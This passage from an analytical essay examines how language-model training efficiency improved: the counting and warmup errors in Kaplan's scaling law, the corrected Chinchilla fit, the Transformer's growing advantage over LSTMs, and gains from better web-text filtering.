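Chinchilla actually had 70 billion parameters. Matching the learning-rate decay barely changed the exponent, and the final set-up reproduced DeepMind's result with a constant learning rate. The decay could hardly have mattered in Kaplan's experiments, because the best run length at the budgets in question was never more than 10 billion tokens. By that point, a schedule stretched over 131 billion tokens had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%.

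The first real cause was that Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer of the model, and the similar table at the input, out of their parameter counts because the trends looked cleaner without them. The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so it has as many weights as the vocabulary size times the width of the model. Leaving it out is harmless for a large model. But one of their smallest models, with two layers of width 128, had about 0.4 million counted parameters and another 6.4 million (50,257 × 128) in its last layer, so it used about 17 times the compute they counted. Because they underestimated the compute that small models used, their estimate of the best model size at small budgets was too low.

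Warmup also made small compute budgets appear to favour small models trained for long. During warmup, developers raise the learning rate gradually from a tiny value to keep the first steps stable. Kaplan and colleagues spread this over 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The smallest models should have finished training before then, but they had to continue past the optimum to complete the warmup.

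The optimizer settings were the last problem. With a batch of half a million tokens, a small model trained for its optimal length takes only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this and made a rough correction afterward, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. The counting and warmup mistakes explain most of the remaining error. When Porian and colleagues put both back into their tuned set-up, the exponent came out at 0.717.

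Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, independently reached a similar diagnosis. They rewrote DeepMind's formula in terms of the parameters Kaplan had counted and simulated 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, which gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants. They then trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each, and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the ones Kaplan had left out. Porian's experiments are the stronger evidence, because Pearce and Song used such small models and did not notice the warmup problem. Both teams found that the miscounting mattered and the decay did not.

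All these mistakes shrink as models grow, so they mostly distorted the slope of the line that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to small models. Other developers then extrapolated that line a thousandfold.

### An error in the correction

DeepMind's paper also contained a mistake. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by Epoch AI, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods implied 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The constants' error bars were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

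The DeepMind team confirmed the cause. Their fitting program minimized the average error over the runs where it should have used the sum. This made the numbers so small that the program met its stopping condition before it had found the best constants. Rounding made it worse: printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by around 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

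It gives N ∝ C^0.51 and an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods.

The mistake didn't harm Chinchilla, whose size came from the top of the range that the three methods suggested. By the corrected formula, training at 70 tokens per parameter would have wasted only about a sixth more compute at that budget. But Besiroglu and colleagues list several later calculations that used the faulty constants, including some of Epoch's own and a popular blog post on whether developers would run out of text. Nobody published the correction for two years, about as long as Kaplan's rule had stood.

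### What the mistake cost

The corrected formula also lets us calculate how much compute Kaplan's error wasted. The table compares Kaplan's rule with a split of 20 tokens per parameter, and the last column gives the compute-equivalent gain from switching.

| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | 20 tokens per parameter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.0 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | the same | 1.0 |
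| 10^21 | 4.7 billion, 36 billion | 2.9 billion, 58 billion | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 25 billion, 66 billion | 9.1 billion, 183 billion | 1.4 |
| 3.15 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 312 billion, 168 billion | 51 billion, 1.0 trillion | 2.9 |

The two rules cross at about a billion parameters, near the top of the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, so nobody working at that scale would have noticed anything wrong. This scale-dependent gain kept growing with the training budget, and one published estimate puts it at a factor of 3.7 for training runs of 2023 scale.

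Developers lost less than the last row suggests because they didn't follow the rule exactly. GPT-3, for example, was much smaller than the rule recommended. By the same calculation, the better split would have improved efficiency by a factor of 1.6 for GPT-3, 2.0 for Gopher and 2.9 for Megatron-Turing. At the usual pace of efficiency gains, that is roughly half a year to a year of progress.

These estimates are extrapolations, since DeepMind's valley experiments stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of GPT-3's budget. The estimates may well be too low for models trained on the fewest tokens per parameter. In DeepMind's data, the five runs with the lowest ratios, all below 0.4, had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets, which the formula does not capture.

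Developers could also get this gain only once. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute, so a developer who is roughly right has little more to gain from adjusting the balance of model size and data.

### What it would have cost to find it sooner

A team could have tested the rule in 2020 by running DeepMind's valley experiment, which trains models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets to find the size with the lowest loss. One run at each budget adds up to 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so seven sizes per budget would take 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 11% of what GPT-3 used. If we assume that a V100 chip rented for $1.50 an hour and ran at a quarter of its peak speed, a dollar bought about 7 × 10^16 FLOP in 2020. The experiment would then have cost around $500,000, compared with about $4.4 million for GPT-3's training run.

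That was out of reach for most university groups but not for OpenAI. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for Kaplan's standard length already used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The better split would have saved about 40% of GPT-3's compute, or $1.7 million at the assumed price, so the experiment would have paid for itself on the first large model. Enough text was also available for the experiment. DeepMind repeated it on C4, a public collection of web text that Google researchers described in 2020, and got an exponent of 0.50. But training GPT-3 itself on a trillion tokens would have needed far more text than developers were using at the time, and collecting it would have added to the cost.

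A smaller check might not have revealed the difference. At 10^21 FLOP, the corrected formula predicts that the losses of the two recommended model sizes differ by only 0.009, which is less than the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between runs differing only in their random starts.

With hindsight, the error could have been found with much less compute. Counting the last layer requires only a reanalysis of finished runs. Porian and colleagues used about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP to make the full set of corrections on one dataset, including a round of tuning and the main experiment, which would have cost about $5,000 at 2020 prices. But researchers would have had reason to do the tuning only if they already suspected that the small models were the source of the error.

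Kaplan and colleagues had some reason to doubt their rule, because it conflicted with another of their own results. The rule made training data grow with compute as C^0.27, but their study of overfitting implied that data should grow as C^0.54. The two trends would meet at around 10^12 parameters and 10,000 petaflop-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP), give or take a factor of ten. The researchers called this point "many orders of magnitude away" and guessed that it might mark the limit of what a model can learn from text. GPT-3, later the same year, used more than a third of that compute. They also mentioned work from 2017 that had found the opposite of their result, that data should grow faster than model size.

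Other research seemed to support the rule. Later in 2020 Tom Henighan and colleagues found roughly the same exponent for other kinds of data, but Porian and colleagues point out that Henighan's team had made the same mistakes in counting and warmup. In 2022 a DeepMind study of a different network design again trained every model on the same number of tokens. Because these studies reused parts of the original method, they made the rule look better confirmed than it was.

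The delay lasted about two years, from 2020, when budgets first became large enough for the error to matter, to March 2022. Correcting the error improved efficiency by a factor of between 1.6 and 3. A few companies had everything they needed to find this gain, but they had no reason to doubt a rule that fitted all the data anyone had, and very few people had both the budget and the motive to check it. This is better evidence of an overhang than the late normalization tricks, because the gain was real at the budgets of the time and no existing method provided it. But it is evidence of a particular kind of overhang, in which everyone had copied a wrong setting that one careful experiment could correct.

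### Training past the optimum

Many developers now deliberately train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer. The 20-token rule minimizes the loss for a given training budget, but a popular model may use more compute answering its users than it used in training. Since a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to process each token, a smaller model saves money on each use.

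According to the corrected formula, a model half the size of the 51-billion-parameter alternative to GPT-3 reaches the same loss if it trains on 2.7 trillion tokens, or about 104 per parameter. Training takes 29% more compute, an extra 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but the smaller model uses 5 × 10^10 fewer FLOP for each token it later processes. This reduction offsets the extra training compute after about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 1.8 billion requests of a thousand tokens each.

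Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked this out for the general case and reached a similar threshold. They recommend that anyone expecting around a billion requests train a smaller model for longer. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. A formula fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimates the benefit of extra tokens at ratios this high, so a very small model needs even more text than the calculation above suggests.

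Kaplan and colleagues had already remarked in 2020 that a smaller model is useful once the cost of running it counts. Training models with this in mind became common practice with the Llama models that Meta released from 2023. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the aim as the best performance within a given budget for inference, the use of a finished model. Training a model this way takes more compute than is needed to reach its loss, so it looks like a step backwards in efficiency if only training compute is counted, even though the model costs its developer less overall.

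## The Transformer and other methods whose gains grow with scale

Kaplan's scaling error didn't reduce efficiency at a billion parameters, but reduced it by a factor of nearly three at GPT-3's budget. The Transformer's advantage over the networks it replaced also seems to grow with scale, but much more strongly. This advantage accounts for most of the algorithmic progress that anyone has traced to particular ideas, so when the Transformer was discovered matters a good deal for any claim that discoveries came late.

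### How the two designs read text

Before 2017 the leading neural language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At step t it computes

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

where x_t is the new token and F is the same function at every step. The network predicts the next token from h_t, so anything it will need later has to survive in the summary. During training, the gradient travels back through all the steps and can shrink or blow up on the way, as it does in a deep network. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, eases this with a separate memory and learned gates that control what to keep, erase and read out.

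Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It has no running summary. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

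Q, K and V hold the lists for the whole passage, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. This operation, called attention, lets a token draw directly on a word 500 tokens back.

Attention takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage length. But during training, a Transformer processes every position in a passage at once, in a few large matrix multiplications, the kind of operation graphics chips are built for. A recurrent network can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. Developers can use more of a chip's capacity by giving a recurrent network many passages to process in parallel, but only up to a point.

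FLOP counts don't include this advantage because they measure the amount of arithmetic, not the time it takes. The gains below are all in FLOP, so the Transformer's speed on parallel hardware is an additional gain.

### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

The most widely quoted measure of algorithmic progress is that language models became 22,000 times more efficient in about a decade. Ho and colleagues derived it from the published record. They collected 231 models with known size, training data and loss on three standard text collections, took the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and let the effective size and data grow with the publication date Y:

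N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)),  D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

The fitted a and b measure how much better later models are than earlier ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Their sum is the growth of effective compute. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, judged them by how well they predicted models left out of the fit, and settled on one in which the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months.

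They call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation of such rates from 2014 to 2023, though later papers often cite it for 2012 to 2023. It is extremely sensitive to the rate. Nine years of halving every 7.5 months gives about 22,000, but halving every 8.4 months gives about 7,400, and the ends of their 95% interval (4.5 and 14.3 months) give 17 million and 190. They also point out that no two models in their data differ in efficiency by even 10,000 times.

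One estimate of the Transformer's effect assumes that it lowers the reducible loss by a fixed percentage. The fitted reduction is 4.6%, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 at 10^25 FLOP, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. Assuming a fixed percentage leaves little room for the gain to depend on scale, and the estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. Hernandez and Brown had earlier found a factor of 61 on a translation test.

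Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection, that the fitted formula may overstate how fast data efficiency improves. The formula calculates this rate as β_year/β, where β_year is how fast the loss falls over time and β is how fast it falls with more data, so an estimate of β that is too small makes progress look too fast. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, while experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37. If the experimental value is right, the estimated rate is roughly nine times too high.

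The bias could arise because developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with better methods can stay ahead with less data, the models trained on the most data will tend to have weaker methods, and data will look less useful than it is. The bias could also go the other way, since the firms with the most data may have the best engineers. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second, with correlations between data and method quality of −0.5 and 0.5.

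A ninefold error in a compounding rate is much worse than a ninefold error in the total. Since 22,000 is about e^10, dividing the exponent by nine reduces the total to a factor of about 3. Whitfill doesn't go that far. The argument covers only the data term, and Whitfill presents the comparison of exponents as a first pass because the two studies differ in other ways. Ho and colleagues attributed their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. Even so, the 22,000 figure is a poor benchmark for anything else.

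More observational data may not settle the matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress from capabilities instead of loss, but it had too few starting models at different levels of compute to test whether gains depend on scale. Whitfill recommended experiments.

### One change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues first took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverted one component at a time to an older version, and measured the extra compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

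| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes (which encode relative distance) instead of the 2017 kind | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

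No single change improved efficiency by a factor of 2, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from the four main changes since 2017 predicts a factor of 3.55, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. The shortfall is about the same in the full comparison with an LSTM, where the predicted gain is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. Components are tuned to one another, so swapping out a single one exaggerates its value. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

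Including generous estimates from other work for mixture-of-experts designs (2), better data (3) and better tokenizers (1.6), the programs that split text into tokens, brings the total to about 76. The figure of 22,000 is 290 times as large.

### A gap that widens

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the missing factor in scale. They trained LSTMs and two kinds of Transformer, one modern and one with the 2017-style components, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. All of them learned from C4, with a learning rate tuned separately for each family. For each design they fitted

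L = 1.9 + A/C^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the modern Transformer's reducible loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a modern Transformer trained with compute C, so the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as C^0.39.

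At a loss of 5.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in 200 for the right token, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. It needed 29 times as much at a loss of 4.4, and about 77 times as much at the training budgets of 2017. The slope of loss against compute was nearly the same for the 2017 and modern Transformers, so the refinements since 2017 seem to give about the same gain at every size. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also hardly changed the slope.

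They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023. At that scale, moving from an LSTM to a Transformer trained under Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold efficiency gain, and correcting the rule adds a further factor of 3.7. The scale-invariant improvements add a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts designs. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

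This leaves a gap of only 6.5 to the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, given how soft the 22,000 is, and the 3,360 has problems of its own:

- **Range.** They fitted the curves to runs of 10^16 FLOP and above, and their largest Transformer used about 2 × 10^17 by the usual formula. The total also compares a 2023 model with an LSTM trained on 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest one they trained.
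- **Slope.** Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, moves the total from 485 to 35,860.
- **Tuning.** LSTMs never had the years of tuning that Transformers got. Gundlach and colleagues allow that more of it might change the LSTM's slope, but such a search would be unaffordable for large models.
- **Data.** They ran no experiments on datasets, and the 3,360 includes nothing for better data or tokenizers. DeepMind's exponent for Transformers on other data was 0.154. That is further from 0.093 than the LSTM is.

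An article in Epoch AI's newsletter, by the person who led the 22,000 study, made the first objection to an earlier version of the experiments, calling an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic. That version had a gap of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP, 26 at 3 × 10^16 and a total of over 20,000 at 10^23. Scaling the current total up to 10^23 with the fitted exponents gives only about 7,000, so the larger budget explains less than half of the difference between the two totals on a log scale.

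There is also some evidence against the predicted gap itself. *ParaRNN* (2025) trained classical recurrent networks with up to 7 billion parameters in parallel and reported that they performed competitively with modern language models. Under the 20-token rule, the largest would have used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. For that budget, the curves of Gundlach and colleagues predict a loss of 2.7 for the Transformer and 3.3 for the LSTM, a difference too large to count as competitive performance. These networks presumably differ a good deal from the single-layer LSTM in the experiments, and *ParaRNN* doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain. Still, part of the 352-fold gain may reflect the weakness of that particular LSTM rather than of recurrent networks in general.

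### Progress relative to what?

If a gain grows with scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but using no new ideas. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency rises by 63% a year. It doesn't rise at all when measured against dense Transformers, which run the whole network for every token, because the gain over them is a constant factor of 2.

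The 63% comes entirely from larger compute budgets. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, and at the fitted slopes, that growth alone widens the gap to the LSTM by a factor of 1.6 or 1.7 each year. Someone who saw only the comparison with LSTMs would conclude that researchers were finding new methods at a steady pace.

The figure of zero progress beyond the dense Transformer assumes that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs is constant across scales. Forethought's 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* questions this, citing one estimate of a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20× gain at 10^20, both growing with compute. The two estimates conflict, but if either is roughly right, there has been progress beyond the dense Transformer too, and an even larger share of total progress depends on scale.

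Progress at constant compute is the most useful figure for judging an overhang. Using the earlier version's numbers, Forethought estimates the gain from 2017 to 2025 at a factor of 21,400 if compute budgets grow as they did, and 155 if they stay at 10^18 FLOP. In the current version, the total gain at 10^16 FLOP is a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Gundlach and colleagues credit to a decade of Moore's law. Developers with small budgets therefore gained far less from the decade's ideas than one would expect from the headline numbers.

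### The same methods at two sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues directly tested whether other methods help more in larger models. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each, adding one method at a time. They measured each method's gain as the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

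| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parallel attention units share keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention (same arithmetic, less moving of data) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position codes | 1.87 | 1.35 |
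| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

They had classed the first two methods as compute-dependent and the others as compute-independent. The first two did hurt less in the larger model, but neither helped at either size, so the experiment showed at most the beginning of a gain that grows with scale. The main benefit of multi-query attention is that the finished model runs faster, and it was never meant to save training compute.

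The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, which doesn't fit the label well. The drop may partly reflect the short runs, since a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000 steps. The reported gain for sparse attention is also odd, because the method ended with a lower loss than the unmodified larger model (3.42 against 3.54), which by the definition above should give a gain of more than 1. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence of how gains change with scale, since this comparison covers only two model sizes a factor of two apart.

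For the Transformer itself, Sanderson and colleagues used the translation results from 2017. On English to German, the base Transformer beat an ensemble of older models using 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of over 20-fold. On English to French, a larger Transformer matched a similar ensemble with about a fiftieth of the compute. Both comparisons overstate the Transformer's advantage, since ensembling is a compute-inefficient way to improve results, but the advantage was obvious as soon as the design existed.

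### A Transformer on 2012 hardware

Suppose someone had invented the Transformer in 2012, five years earlier. AlexNet trained that year for five to six days on two graphics cards, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP if each card managed 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second in practice. The table uses that speed and the fitted curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Time on one 2012 card | Compute an LSTM needs to match it |
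|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | half an hour | 6 times as much |
| 10^16 | 6 hours | 14 times |
| 10^17 | 2 days | 29 times |
| 10^18 | 23 days | about 60 times |

The first two rows lie roughly within the range of the experiments. The last two extrapolate the LSTM's curve by factors of about 30 and 600, which is modest compared with the extrapolation for 2023. So the Transformer did not need modern compute budgets to outperform the LSTM. It would already have had an order-of-magnitude advantage in a six-hour run, though not yet the thousandfold advantage that the same curves give it in 2023.

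Josephson (2025), summarising work with Sanderson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argued that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Tom Davidson replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, but Josephson thinks this overlooks how large a leading laboratory's "small" experiments have become. For the Transformer, at least, the measurements support Davidson's view, because its advantage appears in runs that a university group could have afforded in 2012.

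But the hypothetical inventor would have needed more than the idea of attention. Attention dates from 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added it to a recurrent translation network. The 2017-style Transformer in the experiments also uses residual connections (2015), layer normalization (2016) and a descendant of the optimizer Adam (2014). Without them, training would probably have been fragile. Even with today's knowledge, Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with plain gradient descent at batches of more than 128 passages. Training text would have been less of a problem, since a run of 10^17 FLOP needs well under a billion tokens and the English Wikipedia had more than that.

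The model would also have been unimpressive. At 10^17 FLOP, the curves give a loss of about 4.2 for the Transformer and 4.8 for the LSTM, which means they would typically have given the right token a probability of about one in 67 and one in 119, respectively. Neither could have written a coherent paragraph, and little about the Transformer would have suggested that something like GPT-3 was possible.

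The Transformer appeared in June 2017, about eleven months after layer normalization, the last component it needed, was introduced in July 2016. That delay is short for an idea with such a large gain, so it is poor evidence that the Transformer came late. A longer delay is defensible only if the Transformer's components were late too. Normalization arguably was, by about nine years, and the Transformer could hardly have come before it or some substitute. If so, the late arrival of normalization delayed both its own modest gain and the Transformer's, which was ten times as large.

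## Better training data as a gain that was available all along

The gains in the last section came from changes to the model, and researchers measured them by the loss on fixed collections of text. Loss is a poor measure of gains from better training text, because a model trained mostly on textbooks may predict random web pages worse than another model and still answer more exam questions correctly. Better text is also a natural candidate for an overhang, since the web already existed and choosing pages from it requires no new mathematics or chips.

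### How developers choose the text

Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been running since 2007. Developers first extract the readable text from each page's code. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these include menus and copyright notices, and their documents are about twice as long as those a careful extraction program produces.

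Next they remove duplicates. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built a collection of 15 trillion tokens this way. Their program applied 112 hash functions (which turn text into arbitrary numbers) to every five-word sequence in a document and kept the smallest result from each. Two documents that share a fraction s of their sequences agree on any one of these numbers with probability s. The program grouped the numbers into 14 buckets of 8 and treated two documents as duplicates if all the numbers in any bucket matched, which happens with probability

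1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The chance that the program flags two documents as duplicates is 5% if they are half alike, 77% if they are three quarters alike and almost 100% if they are nine tenths alike. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the web at once, models trained on the remaining text barely improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the text the program had removed, because it contained more ads and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked better.

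The remaining pages go through quality filters. Some are simple rules, such as dropping every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. Others are classifiers, small programs trained to separate good pages from ordinary ones. A common choice is fastText, a 2016 tool that classifies a page by its words and short phrases. The developer trains it on examples of good text and random web text, uses it to score every page, and keeps perhaps the top tenth.

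Developers can also have a language model write the training text (synthetic data) or train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), but both methods require a good model to start with.

### Seven years of recipes and seven years of text

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han compared better data with better models in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and one public text collection. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, imitates GPT-2's training text and holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), holds about a trillion English tokens selected from FineWeb with a fastText classifier.

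Patel and Han trained combinations of the two from scratch at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they chose the model size with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same collection. All the runs used GPT-2's tokenizer. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they calculated compute-equivalent gains from the finished models' scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

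At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Training with that budget at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText was just large enough. Most of the 12-fold gain therefore probably came from which pages the newer collections contain, not how many.

Progress was uneven. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, code and patents, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think that little of this material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. A programming test would presumably have ranked the collections differently.

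### Why the two gains don't multiply

Patel and Han concluded that the two gains are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and a formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains were independent, they should multiply to a factor of about 44. But when they compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, the gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years.

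The gap remains when their error bars are included. The joint rate's range (1.49 to 1.65 a year, one standard deviation either way) gives a total of 11 to 20, while the low ends of the two separate rates multiply to 26.

The 88% is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and that the two gains build up evenly over the years but increasingly overlap, until the combined gain is 15 instead of 44. On a seven-by-seven grid, this overlap would account for only about 3% of the variation in scores. The additive formula could therefore explain 88% with or without the overlap, especially since the grid had only one run per combination.

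Scale may explain part of the shortfall. With 2025 data, a model needs only about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the score that once took 10^19 FLOP, and better recipes may help less at that smaller scale. Patel and Han suspect that some recipe changes, including OLMo-2's normalization layers, help mainly in larger runs. Better data and better recipes may also fix some of the same weaknesses, as refinements to the Transformer did when Gundlach and colleagues measured them together. Noise in the tests probably contributes too.

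The figure of 15 is the better measure of the total gain because it compares complete systems, but it doesn't cleanly separate the contributions of data and models. If the data improved first, it would account for a factor of 12 and the recipes for the remaining 1.25. If the recipes improved first, they would account for a factor of 3.7 and the data for about 4, a nearly even split.

### Was most algorithmic progress really data?

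The experiment closely resembles one that the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder they call algorithmic, and Millidge argued that much of the remainder is better data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba. It has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, and he thinks that matching it by training on the kind of text used for Llama 2 would take many orders of magnitude more compute.

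Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages with little filtering. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but the tests don't measure that. He also points to laboratories' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI laboratories.

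This is his judgement from experience, and he gives no detailed evidence for it. Qwen3 also trained on more text than Llama 2, so the comparison mixes quantity with quality. Epoch AI has likewise suggested that most software progress may come from data quality. The small factor that Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained doesn't count against this, because their analysis and the estimate they were explaining both measured loss.

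Patel and Han's result supports Millidge's argument at small scale, but it does not test the part of it he cares about most. Their collections come almost entirely from the public web and include none of the expert-written answers or purpose-built exercises that laboratories now buy.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training a small chat model from scratch, is a popular example of a sudden fall in cost. In January 2026 he reported matching GPT-2 in about three hours on a server with eight H100 chips, for about $73. He put the cost of OpenAI's original run at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, halving every nine months. This is close to the usual trend for language models, even though the fall includes the effect of cheaper hardware.

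In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes guessed how the 600 might divide:

| Source | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better model designs and training methods | 5 |
| Engineering that gets more out of a given chip | 2.5 |

He presented this as a quick check that his general picture was plausible and did not test it. But nanochat's public leaderboard on GitHub gives some support for the large share he assigns to data. Between late January and early February 2026, changes to the model size, number format and batch size cut the training time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. In March, switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset cut it to 2.02 hours, a 1.37-fold speedup, which is slightly more than Muon gives over AdamW.

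The comparison with GPT-2 favors nanochat, because "matching" here means reaching the same score on CORE, an average over 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge. Nanochat's contributors use CORE to choose their changes. OpenAI could not have done this for GPT-2, because *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CORE five years after OpenAI trained the model.

### What a team could have done in 2019

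Results from Li and colleagues can be used to estimate how much of the data gain was available earlier. They held the training recipe fixed and varied only the text, which they drew from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. The CORE score rescales each test so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It rose from 30.2 for a model trained with 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP to 44.1 for one trained with 5.7 × 10^21, or about 3 points per doubling of compute, so gains in points can be roughly converted to compute.

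Careful text extraction was the largest single improvement measured at the smaller size. It raised the score from 20.7 to 24.5, equivalent to using about 2.4 times as much compute. Tools for this existed in 2019, and OpenAI had used two of them for GPT-2's text. Yet several well-known public collections, from C4 to RedPajama in 2023, relied on Common Crawl's ready-made text files.

Filtering is harder to judge. These are some of the results for models of 1.4 billion parameters:

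| Filter, applied after the usual rules | CORE | Possible in 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | yes |
| Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge each page | 28.6 | no |
| Keeping pages that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 | yes |
| Keeping pages where its likeliest next words score high | 29.2 | yes |
| fastText, trained on questions and answers | 30.2 | partly |

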